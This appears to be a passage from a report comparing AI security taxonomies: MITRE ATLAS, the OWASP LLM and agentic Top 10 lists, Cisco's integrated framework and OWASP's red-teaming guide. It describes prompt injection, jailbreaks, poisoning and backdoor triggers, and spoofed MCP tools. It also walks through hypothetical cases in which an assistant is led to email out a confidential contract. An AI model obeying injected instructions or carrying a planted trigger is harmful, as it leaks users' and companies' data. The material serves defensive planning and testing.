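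Published reviews disagree about how well ATLAS covers agents. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds gaps in its coverage of how agent systems coordinate their work, content safety, and attacks that combine text with images or sound. Three months later, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) counted coverage of prompt injection that spreads between agents among ATLAS's strengths. Cisco was presenting a competing framework, and MITRE has added many agent techniques since. The criticism about images was already too broad, because an entry from March 2025, LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068), covers instructions hidden in an image's pixels or a file's metadata. Cisco's criticism about content safety is fair, because ATLAS includes societal harm as something an attacker may cause but doesn't divide harmful content into types that a tester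 could work through.

### Planning an exercise

ATLAS is well suited to planning a red-team exercise because an exercise also proceeds in steps. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends chaining several ATLAS techniques. For example, an attacker could plant a prompt injection in a document, use a jailbreak to extend what the agent will do, and then misuse a tool to reach a database. Planners would take the surrounding steps, such as using stolen passwords, from ATT&CK.

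For attack A, the chain could run from Indirect Prompt Injection through Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) to Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. If the model doesn't follow the injected instructions, the team should continue the exercise. It can supply the malicious tool request itself and test whether the remaining controls stop the contract from being exfiltrated.

Teams that use ATLAS and ATT&CK together have to track changes in both. In April 2026, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced that ATT&CK had split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, but the July release of ATLAS still has the single tactic. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October says that version 20 of ATT&CK added techniques focused on AI. A Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), says these include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents. Both catalogues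 now have entries for such attacks.

ATLAS gives little help in deciding which chain to test first. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means a red team or similar group has shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. These grades don't measure likelihood or damage. MITRE grades direct injection as Realized and indirect injection as Demonstrated, but indirect injection may be the greater risk for a company whose assistant reads outside email.

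Some grades also look wrong. For example, MITRE grades Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) as only Feasible, although its description of the technique mentions significant losses to businesses and cites a reported $25 million fraud at the engineering firm Arup. PromptRiskDB attaches numerical "priority scores" to techniques, but these are not MITRE's ranking, since MITRE's data file has no such field.

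MITRE builds the catalogue from research, demonstrations and incidents, so a new kind of attack can be listed only after it becomes known. Frequent releases shorten the delay, but a team that tests only listed techniques is still testing only for attacks that others have already found.

ATLAS covers only harm that involves an attacker. Every tactic's description begins with "The adversary is", so ATLAS has no category for a chatbot that gives an ordinary user a dangerously wrong answer. It covers a model's false statements only when someone exploits them, for instance by registering a software package under a name that an LLM tends to invent. For accidental failures, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) points to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that includes the social and ethical effects of AI failures.

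ATLAS also doesn't assign its techniques to layers. MITRE labels them by platform (predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or enterprise systems), so a tester can see what kind of system is at risk. Indirect prompt injection has the generative and agentic labels regardless of whether the best fix is to retrain the model or to restrict the application. The mitigations don't show which layer to fix either. Those listed for prompt injection include AI Telemetry Logging, which can help a company detect an unsafe prompt but doesn't by itself stop the model from following it.

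## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications: a ranked list checked against incidents

MITRE's catalogue gives testers many techniques but no order in which to try them. OWASP ranks its risks so that developers and security staff with limited time can start with the most pressing ones. It has published three editions of its Top 10 for LLM applications, and the latest is the first for which it checked practitioners' opinions against records of real incidents. Prompt injection ranked first again, although it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had been based on incidents alone.

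### Three editions

The project began in 2023. The second edition, labelled 2025, is dated November 2024 (OWASP, 2024), and the third is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a guide on a Taiwanese developers' site, reports that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the newest on 12 August.

Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming software, traced each entry back through the earlier editions:

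| 2026 rank and name | What can go wrong | 2025 rank | 2023 rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data gets out through a channel nobody authorised | 2 | 6 |
| 3. Excessive Agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs | 6 | 8 |
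| 4. Supply Chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is unsafe or a fake | 3 | 5 |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts training data, looked-up documents or the model itself | 4 | 3 (Training Data Poisoning) |
| 6. Unbounded Consumption | Users can run up huge costs, overload the service or copy the model | 10 | 4 (Model Denial of Service) |
| 7. Misinformation | People or software act on a believable falsehood from the model | 9 | 9 (Overreliance) |
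| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | Users extract or work out instructions and other text meant only for the model | 7 (System Prompt Leakage) | Not listed |
| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Attackers exploit the similarity search that selects documents for the model | 8 | Not listed |
| 10. Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 2 (Insecure Output Handling) |

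Two of the 2023 entries no longer exist separately. OWASP divided Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from. It moved Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption because an attacker who copies a model by querying it exploits unlimited use. Query limits help against both problems, but a tester looking for model extraction might not look under a heading about consumption.

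OWASP numbers each risk by its rank, so the same identifier can refer to different risks in different editions. "LLM06" meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and now means Unbounded Consumption. A test report therefore needs to include the year, as in LLM06:2025.

### Wider entries under familiar names

The 2026 edition still has ten entries, but OWASP broadened several of them because it thought that adding narrow new categories would fragment the list.

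Prompt injection now explicitly includes instructions hidden in images and audio. It also covers instructions that persist in an agent's memory or a RAG store and affect later sessions.

The entry also has more on agents. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes an example in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form. These channels give the attacker almost no access, but staff trust them. When an employee's LLM tool reads the text, it may use its own much greater permissions to copy code or empty a database.

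OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure because the system prompt is only part of what an application gives the model without showing the user. The new entry also covers developer instructions, policy text from a RAG store, and schemas that describe the tools the model can call and the inputs they take. An attacker who learns these details can write a better injection or find a more useful tool to misuse. OWASP advises developers to assume that users will discover all of this hidden context. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, adds that developers should keep passwords and access tokens out of it and not make it the only control on what a user may do. The hypothetical office assistant breaks this rule if its system prompt is the only thing that stops it from disclosing contracts.

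Because OWASP chose to widen entries, a high rank also partly reflects how broad an entry is. If OWASP had split prompt injection into text, image and memory attacks, each would have received fewer votes and covered fewer incidents.

### Jailbreaks and poisoning

According to an advisory hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, OWASP treats jailbreaking as the kind of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely. This follows from OWASP's definition of prompt injection, which depends on what the developer intended. A developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests doesn't intend it to comply with them, so every successful jailbreak counts as prompt injection.

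A jailbreak of a model with no system prompt therefore counts as prompt injection for OWASP, though arguably not for NIST. The difference seldom matters to OWASP's readers, who build applications that nearly always have a system prompt. But OWASP's prompt injection category, LLM01, is so broad that a team could record it as tested after trying many jailbreaks through the chat window, without ever testing an instruction planted in an email.

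Data and model poisoning share an entry because OWASP no longer limits poisoning to training. Respan says the entry covers every point where a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, from the first training run to the distribution of the finished model. The 2026 edition adds the misuse of fine-tuning to remove safety behaviour or install a trigger. Eric points out that these attacks all corrupt something the system keeps between requests. Checks on a single request can't replace checks on where the data and the model came from. Attack B, the contractor's poisoned examples, fits this entry well.

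A malicious document in a RAG store is harder to classify. It is poisoning if it corrupts what the system retrieves, and prompt injection if it contains an instruction. It may also belong under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. A RAG system finds relevant documents by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. OWASP reserves this entry for attacks on that comparison, many of which work even when the document contains no instruction. The three cases need different tests, so a tester should record how the document caused harm as well as where it was.

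### Three-quarters votes, one-quarter incidents

OWASP based the earlier rankings on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For 2026 it kept the practitioners' vote and added a count of incidents. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes the method in most detail. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

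The project leaders said they favoured the vote because they consider the list a consensus product and didn't want one noisy year of data to overrule the people who defend these systems. They thought a quarter weight for the data was enough to move an entry by a tier where opinion and evidence were far apart. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision.

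The weights alone don't determine the result, because OWASP could have combined ranks, scores or something else. OWASP's announcement and the accounts from ReversingLabs, Respan and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) don't give a formula, but the published results make a weighted average of ranks unlikely.

Voters put prompt injection first. On incidents it fell outside the top ten, so its incident rank was 11 or worse, which also means that OWASP must have counted more than ten candidate categories. Its best possible average, where lower is better, would have been:

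0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If it ranked second in both, its weighted average was 2.0 and it should have come first. Even if it had ranked second in the vote and seventh in the incidents, its average would have been 3.25 (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 7), low enough to beat prompt injection.

A weighted average of vote and incident scores could produce the published order. Suppose, with invented figures on a scale from 0 to 100, that prompt injection scored 100 in the vote and 0 on incidents, while disclosure scored 60 and 50. If votes counted for 75% and incidents for 25%, prompt injection would lead by 75 to 57.5. Disclosure would lead by 80 to 75 if it had scored 90 in the vote, or by 55 to 50 if the original scores were weighted equally. OWASP may instead have sorted the risks into tiers and used incidents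 to move them up or down. Without the formula and the underlying scores, outsiders can't tell whether prompt injection led by a wide margin or ranks first only because of the weights chosen.

### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the limited number of public prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the 2026 document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP concludes that the public count understates the risk.

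This is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it. A high count would have shown that prompt injection was dangerous, and OWASP reads the low count as a sign that it is dangerous and well defended. Invicti goes further and says that low counts mean the defences are working. That is hard to reconcile with other statements from people at OWASP. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June. Attackers also hijacked every model at least once in CAISI's large competition. If defences are keeping the count down, limits in the applications probably account for much of the effect, because the models are still easy enough to fool.

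Companies spend heavily on preventing leaks of confidential data, yet Sensitive Information Disclosure still ranks high on incidents. For the explanation to hold, defences would have to reduce reports of prompt injection much more than reports of disclosure.

The way OWASP sorted the incidents may explain part of the difference. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system, such as prompt injection. The middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse: Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. The final harm is at the centre. A single incident can pass through all three. In attack A, a hidden instruction arrives by email, the assistant has more power to send messages than it needs, and a company contract leaks. The public record might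 mention only the leak. If OWASP gave each incident one label, it could easily have filed this one under disclosure and missed the injection that caused it.

Other explanations concern what gets into a database. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, and a weakness shared by all LLMs doesn't fit that format well. Victims also may not notice an injected instruction that they can't see. Finally, 1,075 records, or 14% of the collection, lack enough detail to classify. That is more than the average of about 660 classified incidents for each of the ten categories, so if injections were unusually common among the vague reports, their true rank could be much higher.

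It's also possible that few criminals have used prompt injection so far, perhaps because stolen passwords are easier. This is consistent with MITRE's evidence grade for indirect injection, which records successful demonstrations but no confirmed use by real attackers.

Each explanation predicts something that OWASP or others could check:

| Explanation for the low count | What the data should show if it is right |
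| --- | --- |
| Defenders stop most attempts | Security logs contain many blocked attempts, and poorly defended companies suffer far more successful ones |
| Classifiers filed injections under their consequences | A second reading that records both cause and harm finds many injections among the disclosure and agency incidents |
| Public databases leave injections out | Private bug reports and red-team findings contain a much larger share of injections |
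| Victims do not notice | Searches of old emails and agent logs find successful attacks that nobody reported |
| Few attackers try it | Decoy assistants attract few attempts, and logs are quiet even at poorly defended companies |

The second reading would be the easiest place to start, because OWASP already has the records. The answer affects whether prompt injection belongs in first place. If injections are hidden among other incidents, they cause more harm than the count suggests, and the voters were right to rank them highly. If few attackers try them, the voters may be reacting to demonstrations and news coverage, though a company might still want to prepare before that changes.

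### Misinformation, which voters ranked low

Misinformation had the widest gap between the vote and the incidents. It ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. It finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

OWASP argues for taking it more seriously because software increasingly acts on what models produce. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, which wastes three hours of an engineer's time. An agent with permission to change a live system could act on the same false finding and do more damage.

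The choice of databases probably contributed to the gap too. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, so a database of AI harms will contain many ordinary mistakes. The people affected can often see that an answer was wrong, but a hidden instruction may leave no sign for them to report. Security practitioners may also have voted for the problems they consider their job. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, says the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incident data measures what has caused harm.

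Neither number measures severity. An engineer's wasted afternoon and a stolen customer database each count as one incident, so a risk can have the most incidents and still deserve a modest rank. But the gap is a good reason for testers to include ordinary questions from well-meaning users, which MITRE ATLAS leaves out.

### The separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose identifiers begin with "ASI". According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model that serves as a component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that calls tools, keeps memory between sessions, and affects other systems.

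The closest counterpart to prompt injection on the agentic list is the top entry, Agent Goal Hijacking (ASI01). The new name describes the effect on the agent rather than the attacker's method. The advisory hosted by CIRCL calls prompt injection the dominant way agents fail. An injection that is stored in an agent's memory also fits Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06), which is mentioned on OWASP's project page.

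The division is less clear in practice. Because the office assistant sends emails, attack A is goal hijacking on the agentic list, but it also involves prompt injection, excessive agency and disclosure on the LLM list. OWASP accepts that many real incidents fall on the boundary and advises reading both lists.

Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth place to third on the LLM list, is largely a problem of agents. In the September announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity says this is the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. The Japanese column notes that OWASP added little to the entry, and concludes that a problem people had long expected is now occurring in real systems.

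### Assuming the model will be fooled

The 2026 edition mainly advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Wilson says that in the project's early days people thought prompt injection resembled SQL injection, which careful developers can largely avoid. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

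For an agent, this mostly means limiting its tools and permissions. An assistant that only needs to read a mailbox should not be able to send from it. If it does need to send, OWASP recommends that ordinary software with fixed rules check each sensitive action just before it happens. Dave Hayes of the identity software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that the approach is attractive because permissions can be predictable even when the model isn't.

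Citadelo, a security-testing company, advises companies to run an agent's tools with the user's permissions, so that the agent can never do more than the user could. This prevents some attacks, but the employee in attack A is allowed to open the contract and to email outsiders, so the assistant could still send it. The company would need a narrower rule, such as requiring the employee to approve any message to a new address after the assistant has read outside mail.

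According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders see this approach in all ten entries and believe they can now support it with evidence. The evidence is indirect. Frequent incidents of excessive agency show that broad permissions are dangerous, but the count doesn't compare systems with strict limits to those without. Eric went through the recommended defences one by one and found the approach less universal. Six of the ten entries relied mainly on limiting permissions, checking authorisation outside the model or handling its output safely. Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning depended more on knowing where models and data came from, Unbounded Consumption on spending limits, and Misinformation on checking facts.

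Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts the principle but expects companies to respond by adding more approval steps. He argues that an agent produces new behaviour every time it runs, so nobody can approve all of it beforehand. He thinks companies would do better to detect failures quickly and let the system correct itself. His objection is strongest against reviews of an agent's plans. A fixed limit on who can receive an email doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do, and detecting a leaked contract quickly doesn't stop it from leaving the company.

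The Top 10 lists risks, and OWASP puts test procedures in separate red teaming and testing guides. Respan suggests sorting the ten entries by the access each test needs. A tester with only a chat window can try prompt injection or look for hidden context, but testing for supply chain problems and poisoning requires access to the data, the model files and the build process. A tester without that access should report those two entries as "not tested".

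## Cisco's framework: security and safety risks in one hierarchy

Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, released in December 2025, aims to be comprehensive. It has more than 150 techniques and subtechniques, compared with ten entries in OWASP's list. They range from prompt injection and stolen model weights to hate speech and bad medical advice.

### Four levels

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* arranges threats in levels, from an attacker's broad aim down to the exact tools and steps:

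| Level | What it describes | Entries | Form of identifier | Main audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | What the attacker wants | 19 | OB-001 | Executives |
| Technique | How the attacker goes about it | 40 | AITech-1.1 | Security leaders |
| Subtechnique | A particular variant of the technique | 112 | AISubtech-1.1.1 | Engineers and researchers |
| Procedure | The exact tools, code and steps | Not counted | None | Red teams and threat analysts |

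The audiences come from *The New Baseline for AI Security*, a Cisco blog post that introduced the framework. Cisco doesn't count procedures because there are so many and they change so quickly.

MITRE's ATLAS has a similar structure, but an ATLAS tactic is the attacker's aim at one step of an attack, whereas a Cisco objective is meant to be the attacker's ultimate goal. Cisco assigns each technique to one objective, though it accepts that many techniques serve several.

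Cisco illustrates one branch of its hierarchy with an agent that looks up records using a database tool. The agent reaches the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. An attacker registers a malicious tool with the same name and a higher priority, so the agent's queries go to the attacker instead.

Cisco's objective for this attack is Masquerading / Obfuscation / Impersonation (OB-003). The only technique under it has the same name (AITech-3.1), so it adds no detail. The subtechniques separate Identity Obfuscation (AISubtech-3.1.1), such as a false claim to be an administrator, from Trusted Agent Spoofing (AISubtech-3.1.2), which covers the fake tool. The procedure would be the exact registration that the attacker submitted. An executive could learn from the objective that impersonation is a risk, but a tester would need the subtechnique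 to know that the agent should check where its tools come from.

### Where the main attacks belong

Cisco's appendix places the attacks as follows:

| Attack | Objective | Technique or subtechnique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt injection | Goal Hijacking (OB-001) | Direct Prompt Injection (AITech-1.1) |
| Indirect prompt injection | Goal Hijacking (OB-001) | Indirect Prompt Injection (AITech-1.2) |
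| Jailbreak | Jailbreak (OB-002) | Jailbreak (AITech-2.1) |
| Training data poisoning | Feedback Loop Manipulation (OB-006) | Training Data Poisoning (AITech-6.1) |
| Backdoor | Supply Chain Compromise (OB-009) | Backdoors and Trojans (AISubtech-9.2.2) |
| Supply chain tampering | Supply Chain Compromise (OB-009) | Model or Agentic System Manipulation (AITech-9.1), Detection Evasion (AITech-9.2), Dependency / Plugin Compromise (AITech-9.3) |
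| Model extraction | Model Theft / Extraction (OB-010) | Model Extraction (AITech-10.1) |

Cisco, like MITRE but unlike OWASP, separates jailbreaks from prompt injection. The two categories overlap, because Cisco also describes direct injection as a way to bypass safety constraints. A jailbreak that a user types into a chat window could therefore fit either category.

Attack B, the contractor's poisoned examples, falls under two objectives. The examples themselves are classified as training data poisoning, but the trigger they create is classified under supply chain compromise. Training Data Poisoning has three subtechniques, Knowledge Base Poisoning, Reinforcement Biasing and Reinforcement Signal Corruption, and none is an obvious place for malicious fine-tuning examples. Knowledge Base Poisoning is also an odd fit for the category, since a document in a RAG store isn't used for training.

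The supply chain branch is broader than NIST's and includes ordinary malicious code in a model file. Cisco has also published a list of 22 supply chain threats and another of 14 threats to MCP, with severity ratings and mitigation advice. Attack C still has no exact match among the numbered entries, because the dependency entries cover malicious or substituted packages and the company's library was genuine but old.

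Cisco's identifiers are inconsistent, so testers should write the name of an entry next to its code. In the body of Cisco's report, OB-002 is data theft and AITech-1.3 is Multi-Agent Prompt Injection, but in the appendix OB-002 is Jailbreak and AITech-1.3 is Goal Manipulation. *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, 2026), a set of slides by the framework's lead author, uses 9.1.3 for code obfuscation in one table and for unauthorised network access in another.

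### Harmful content as a branch of the tree

Cisco defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, loss of availability and loss of integrity. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. Many organisations treat the two separately. Cisco's main design choice was to put them in one scheme, because a single attack can cause both security and safety failures. In its example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past content filters and steals proprietary training data at the same time.

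The safety half consists of 25 categories of harmful content, which Cisco compiled from research, public datasets, standards and existing guardrails. Sixteen concern direct harm to people or society, such as harassment, self-harm and terrorism. The other nine cover cyberattacks, false or unauthorised professional advice, intellectual property and private data.

All 25 safety categories are subtechniques of a single technique, Harmful Content (AITech-15.1), which is the only technique under objective OB-015. They make up more than a fifth of the subtechniques but fall under one of the 19 objectives. The other objectives contain the attacks that might produce the content.

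A tree is an awkward way to show that one attack has two effects. If a jailbreak gets a model to write malware, the tester must record both Jailbreak (AITech-2.1) and Malware / Exploits (AISubtech-15.1.1). Two separate lists, one of attacks and one of harms, would give the same information. The single scheme is still convenient because everyone uses the same set of codes and testers who record the attack are reminded to record the result.

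For attack A, the tester would need at least three codes. The hidden text in the email is Indirect Prompt Injection (AITech-1.2), and sending the contract out is Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling (AISubtech-8.2.3). The leak is also a content harm, Confidential Data (AISubtech-15.1.24), because Cisco mentions contracts in its description of that group. These codes describe the incident well, but a company that counted incidents by code would count the one leaked contract twice, as a privacy violation and as harmful content.

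Cisco recommends testing whether various jailbreak methods can produce each type of harmful content. The framework has five jailbreak subtechniques and 25 types of harmful content, which makes 125 combinations. With 25 attempts at each, the number CAISI used in its repeated attacks, a team would need 3,125 attempts to test one model, not counting tests of indirect injections or tools. Most teams would have to choose what to test, and Cisco suggests choosing by business priorities, risk appetite, industry, regulation and system design, but it doesn't rank the objectives.

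Accidental failures fit the hierarchy less well, because Cisco places them under an attacker's objective even when there is no attacker. A model can invent a fact or give dangerous medical advice to an ordinary user, and Cisco accepts that harmful output can occur without an attack. Its codes for these failures are still useful, since ATLAS leaves such failures out.

Cisco's security leaders have also argued for keeping security and safety apart. *The Domains and Organizational Functions of AI Security*, a later Cisco post that builds on the framework, proposes five domains, including "Securing AI" and "AI Safety". According to the post, the domains involve different threats and controls, and usually different parts of an organisation. A company can follow both approaches by recording problems with the common codes and giving the repairs to separate teams, since the people who can stop a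 chatbot from encouraging self-harm are unlikely to be the ones who secure its server.

The framework is also meant to cover the whole life cycle, from collecting data to responding to incidents. It has entries for attacks at many stages, but Cisco's list of identifiers doesn't mark the stage for each entry or assign it to the model, the application or the infrastructure. Cisco groups its planned defensive advice into areas such as runtime, data and infrastructure security. This is closer to a division by layer, but a tester would still have to match the attacks to those areas.

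### The taxonomy Cisco inherited

Cisco had combined security and safety before 2025. In October 2024 it bought Robust Intelligence, a start-up whose products tested and protected AI models, and it later hosted the company's taxonomy on its own site. Cisco's *AI security and safety taxonomy* had 37 threats in nine groups and already claimed to be the first to combine the two kinds of risk. It labelled each threat as security, privacy, safety or "relevancy", which included off-topic answers and hallucinations. A shorter list, Robust Intelligence's *AI Security Risks*, labelled each risk by whether it arose in development or production.

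The 2025 framework replaced these labels with attacker objectives and added many threats that target agents, including attacks on their memory and on messages between them.

### Cisco's comparison with other frameworks

Amy Chang, who leads AI security research at Cisco, told Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025): "We just found the existing frameworks to be insufficient." Cisco's report supports this with a table that rates each framework "Yes", "Partial" or "No" on seven dimensions. Cisco's own framework gets a "Yes" on all seven. The others fare worse ("Industry" refers to guidelines from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google):

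| Framework | Rated "Yes" | Rated "Partial" | Rated "No" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MITRE ATLAS | AI security | Life cycle; supply chain | Content safety; multiple agents and tools; images, audio and other media; unified integration |
| NIST taxonomy | Life cycle | The other six | None |
| OWASP | AI security | Life cycle; multiple agents and tools; supply chain | Content safety; images, audio and other media; unified integration |
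| Industry | None | The other six | Unified integration |

An appendix explains the ratings in a few paragraphs for each organisation. It doesn't define "Partial", compare the frameworks entry by entry, or test them on a common set of attacks. Cisco also chose the dimensions, and several repeat its own design principles. The "unified integration" dimension, for example, favours Cisco's framework, which has "Integrated" in its name.

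Some ratings conflict with Cisco's other statements. The table gives OWASP a "No" for content safety, but the appendix says OWASP has "limited content safety coverage", which sounds like a "Partial". Cisco counts misinformation as harmful content, and OWASP has an entry for it. The taxonomy that Cisco inherited also matched hate speech to entries in both OWASP's list and ATLAS. These matches are loose, but a rating of "No" is still too strong.

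The "No" for ATLAS on agents and tools was out of date when Cisco published it, because MITRE had added techniques for both three months earlier. NIST's "Partial" for AI security is more surprising, since its taxonomy is almost entirely about AI security and Cisco staff helped write the 2025 edition. When that edition came out, Cisco said the partnership behind it responded to the need for a "comprehensive adversarial AI threat landscape". The "Partial" makes sense only if AI security includes conventional attacks on hosting infrastructure, which NIST leaves to other documents.

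The broader claim is better supported than the individual ratings. None of the other frameworks covers agents, supply chains and types of harmful content in as much detail as Cisco's. OWASP's list is less detailed by design, as Cisco acknowledges, because it is limited to ten entries.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it has built the framework into a product it sells, AI Defense. Customers who believe that other frameworks leave dangerous gaps have a reason to buy a product based on one that Cisco says fills them. The claim may still be true, and anyone can use the framework without buying the product. But without a published method, ratings from a company that benefits from them are weak evidence.

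The table also doesn't show that broader coverage makes entries overlap. Judging by the names of the entries, the fake database tool fits Trusted Agent Spoofing, Namespace Collision (AISubtech-4.3.2), Dependency Name Squatting (AISubtech-9.3.2) and Tool Shadowing (AISubtech-12.1.4), which belong to four different objectives. Two competent testers could find the same flaw, and one could report it to executives as impersonation and the other as supply chain compromise. A company can avoid this by making its own rules about which entry to prefer, but then its figures won't be comparable with anyone else's.

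### Use in 2026

Cisco promises regular updates on its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* page, but as of July 2026 it had not announced a new version there. Chang repeated the comparison table unchanged in the 2026 slides. The table has become dated since then. OWASP's 2026 edition explicitly covers injections in images and audio, and in November NIST released a draft of the edition that will replace the one Cisco rated.

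The slides also show how Cisco uses the framework in its free scanning tools. When the MCP scanner finds a hidden instruction in a tool's description, for example, it reports Tool Poisoning (AISubtech-12.1.2) with high severity. For model files, Chang matches Cisco's entries to those of OWASP, MITRE and NIST. This crosswalk could save a team a lot of work, but some of the matches look wrong. Chang equates code that runs when someone loads a model file with NIST's backdoor poisoning, although NIST removed that kind of attack from its taxonomy. Chang also files a malicious software package under OWASP's Improper Output Handling, although Supply Chain is the obvious choice. The OWASP codes are from the 2025 edition, which is now out of date.

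AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is incorporating Cisco's framework. Cisco is a technical contributor to the standard, so this isn't independent adoption. AIUC-1 connects the attacks in the framework to specific requirements. For direct prompt injection, these are third-party testing, detection of adversarial inputs and real-time filtering. Detection and filtering usually take place in guardrails, so the standard gives testers a better idea of where to look than Cisco's code does.

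Kodathala (2026) used the framework independently in *aiAuthZ*, which presents a gateway that checks whether a user is allowed to take the action an agent requests. Kodathala matched eight classes of attack on agents to the OWASP, MITRE and Cisco schemes. Five classes had a listed match in Cisco's scheme, four in OWASP's and one in MITRE's. These counts don't measure coverage fairly, because Kodathala listed no Cisco entry for indirect prompt injection even though AITech-1.2 has that exact name.

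Kodathala found no match in any of the three for repudiation and record tampering, in which someone denies giving an order or alters the log that would prove they gave it. Cisco's separate supply chain list does include tampering with telemetry and forensic records, so the gap is smaller than it appears in Kodathala's table. But none of Cisco's numbered entries is named for repudiation, a strange omission given that Cisco's definition of AI security includes accountability.

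## OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Guide: three risk headings and four test phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, published in January 2025, sorts risks under three broad headings and divides testing into four phases, which start with the model and work outwards to the people who use the system. A tester who looks up an attack in the NIST, MITRE or Cisco scheme, by contrast, still has to work out which part of the system to test.

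The guide introduces red teaming to a wide audience, from security staff and AI engineers to executives. It defines the practice broadly. Testers look for threats to the operator's security and to users' safety and trust, and they play ordinary users as well as attackers. OWASP also applies the word "adversary" to the model and its output, so a chatbot's wrong answer to an honest question is within scope.

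### Three headings for what can go wrong

| Heading | What it covers | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security, privacy and robustness risk | Prompt injection, data leakage, privacy violations, data poisoning | The operator's security |
| Toxicity, harmful content and interaction risk | Hate, abuse, profanity, biased responses | The users' safety |
| Bias, content integrity and misinformation risk | False or irrelevant answers, answers that the retrieved documents don't support, answers that change when the prompt changes slightly | The users' trust |

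The last column is approximate. OWASP links toxic output to a loss of trust as well as to safety, and an attack on the operator's system can harm a user. In one of the guide's scenarios, an attacker posts a review containing a phishing link. A RAG application retrieves the review and repeats the link in a recommendation, and a customer who clicks on it may get malware or have a password stolen.

The misinformation heading includes mistakes that no attacker provoked. The guide describes a red team that asked a carmaker's Japanese chatbot about legal blood alcohol limits. When the testers asked in English, the chatbot answered from the laws of English-speaking countries. A conventional security tester would have no reason to flag that answer. OWASP also accepts that invention is useful in some applications, so testers need to know an application's purpose before counting a made-up statement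 as a failure.

The headings overlap. Bias appears under both toxicity and misinformation, and robustness appears in the name of the security heading and in the description of the misinformation heading. None of the three descriptions mentions jailbreaks. If a jailbreak makes a model write hate speech, one tester could report a security failure and another a toxicity failure. The guide also lists five threats in its summary and six in its introduction, all without identifiers. The headings are therefore better for explaining the range of risks to managers than for classifying individual findings.

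OWASP discusses multi-agent systems separately, after the three risk headings. It expects attacks that pass through several AI services, poisoned data that spreads from one model to the next, and agents that get around access controls by acting through one another. Its example is a set of exploits against Microsoft's Copilot, shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Most of them relied on weak search permissions rather than a flaw in the model.

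### Choosing the scope

OWASP refers readers to three NIST publications for help deciding what a red teaming exercise should cover. One is the generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered NIST AI 600-1. OWASP summarises the profile's advice as to consider the stage of the life cycle, the source of the risk and its scope, which may be "model, infrastructure, or ecosystem".

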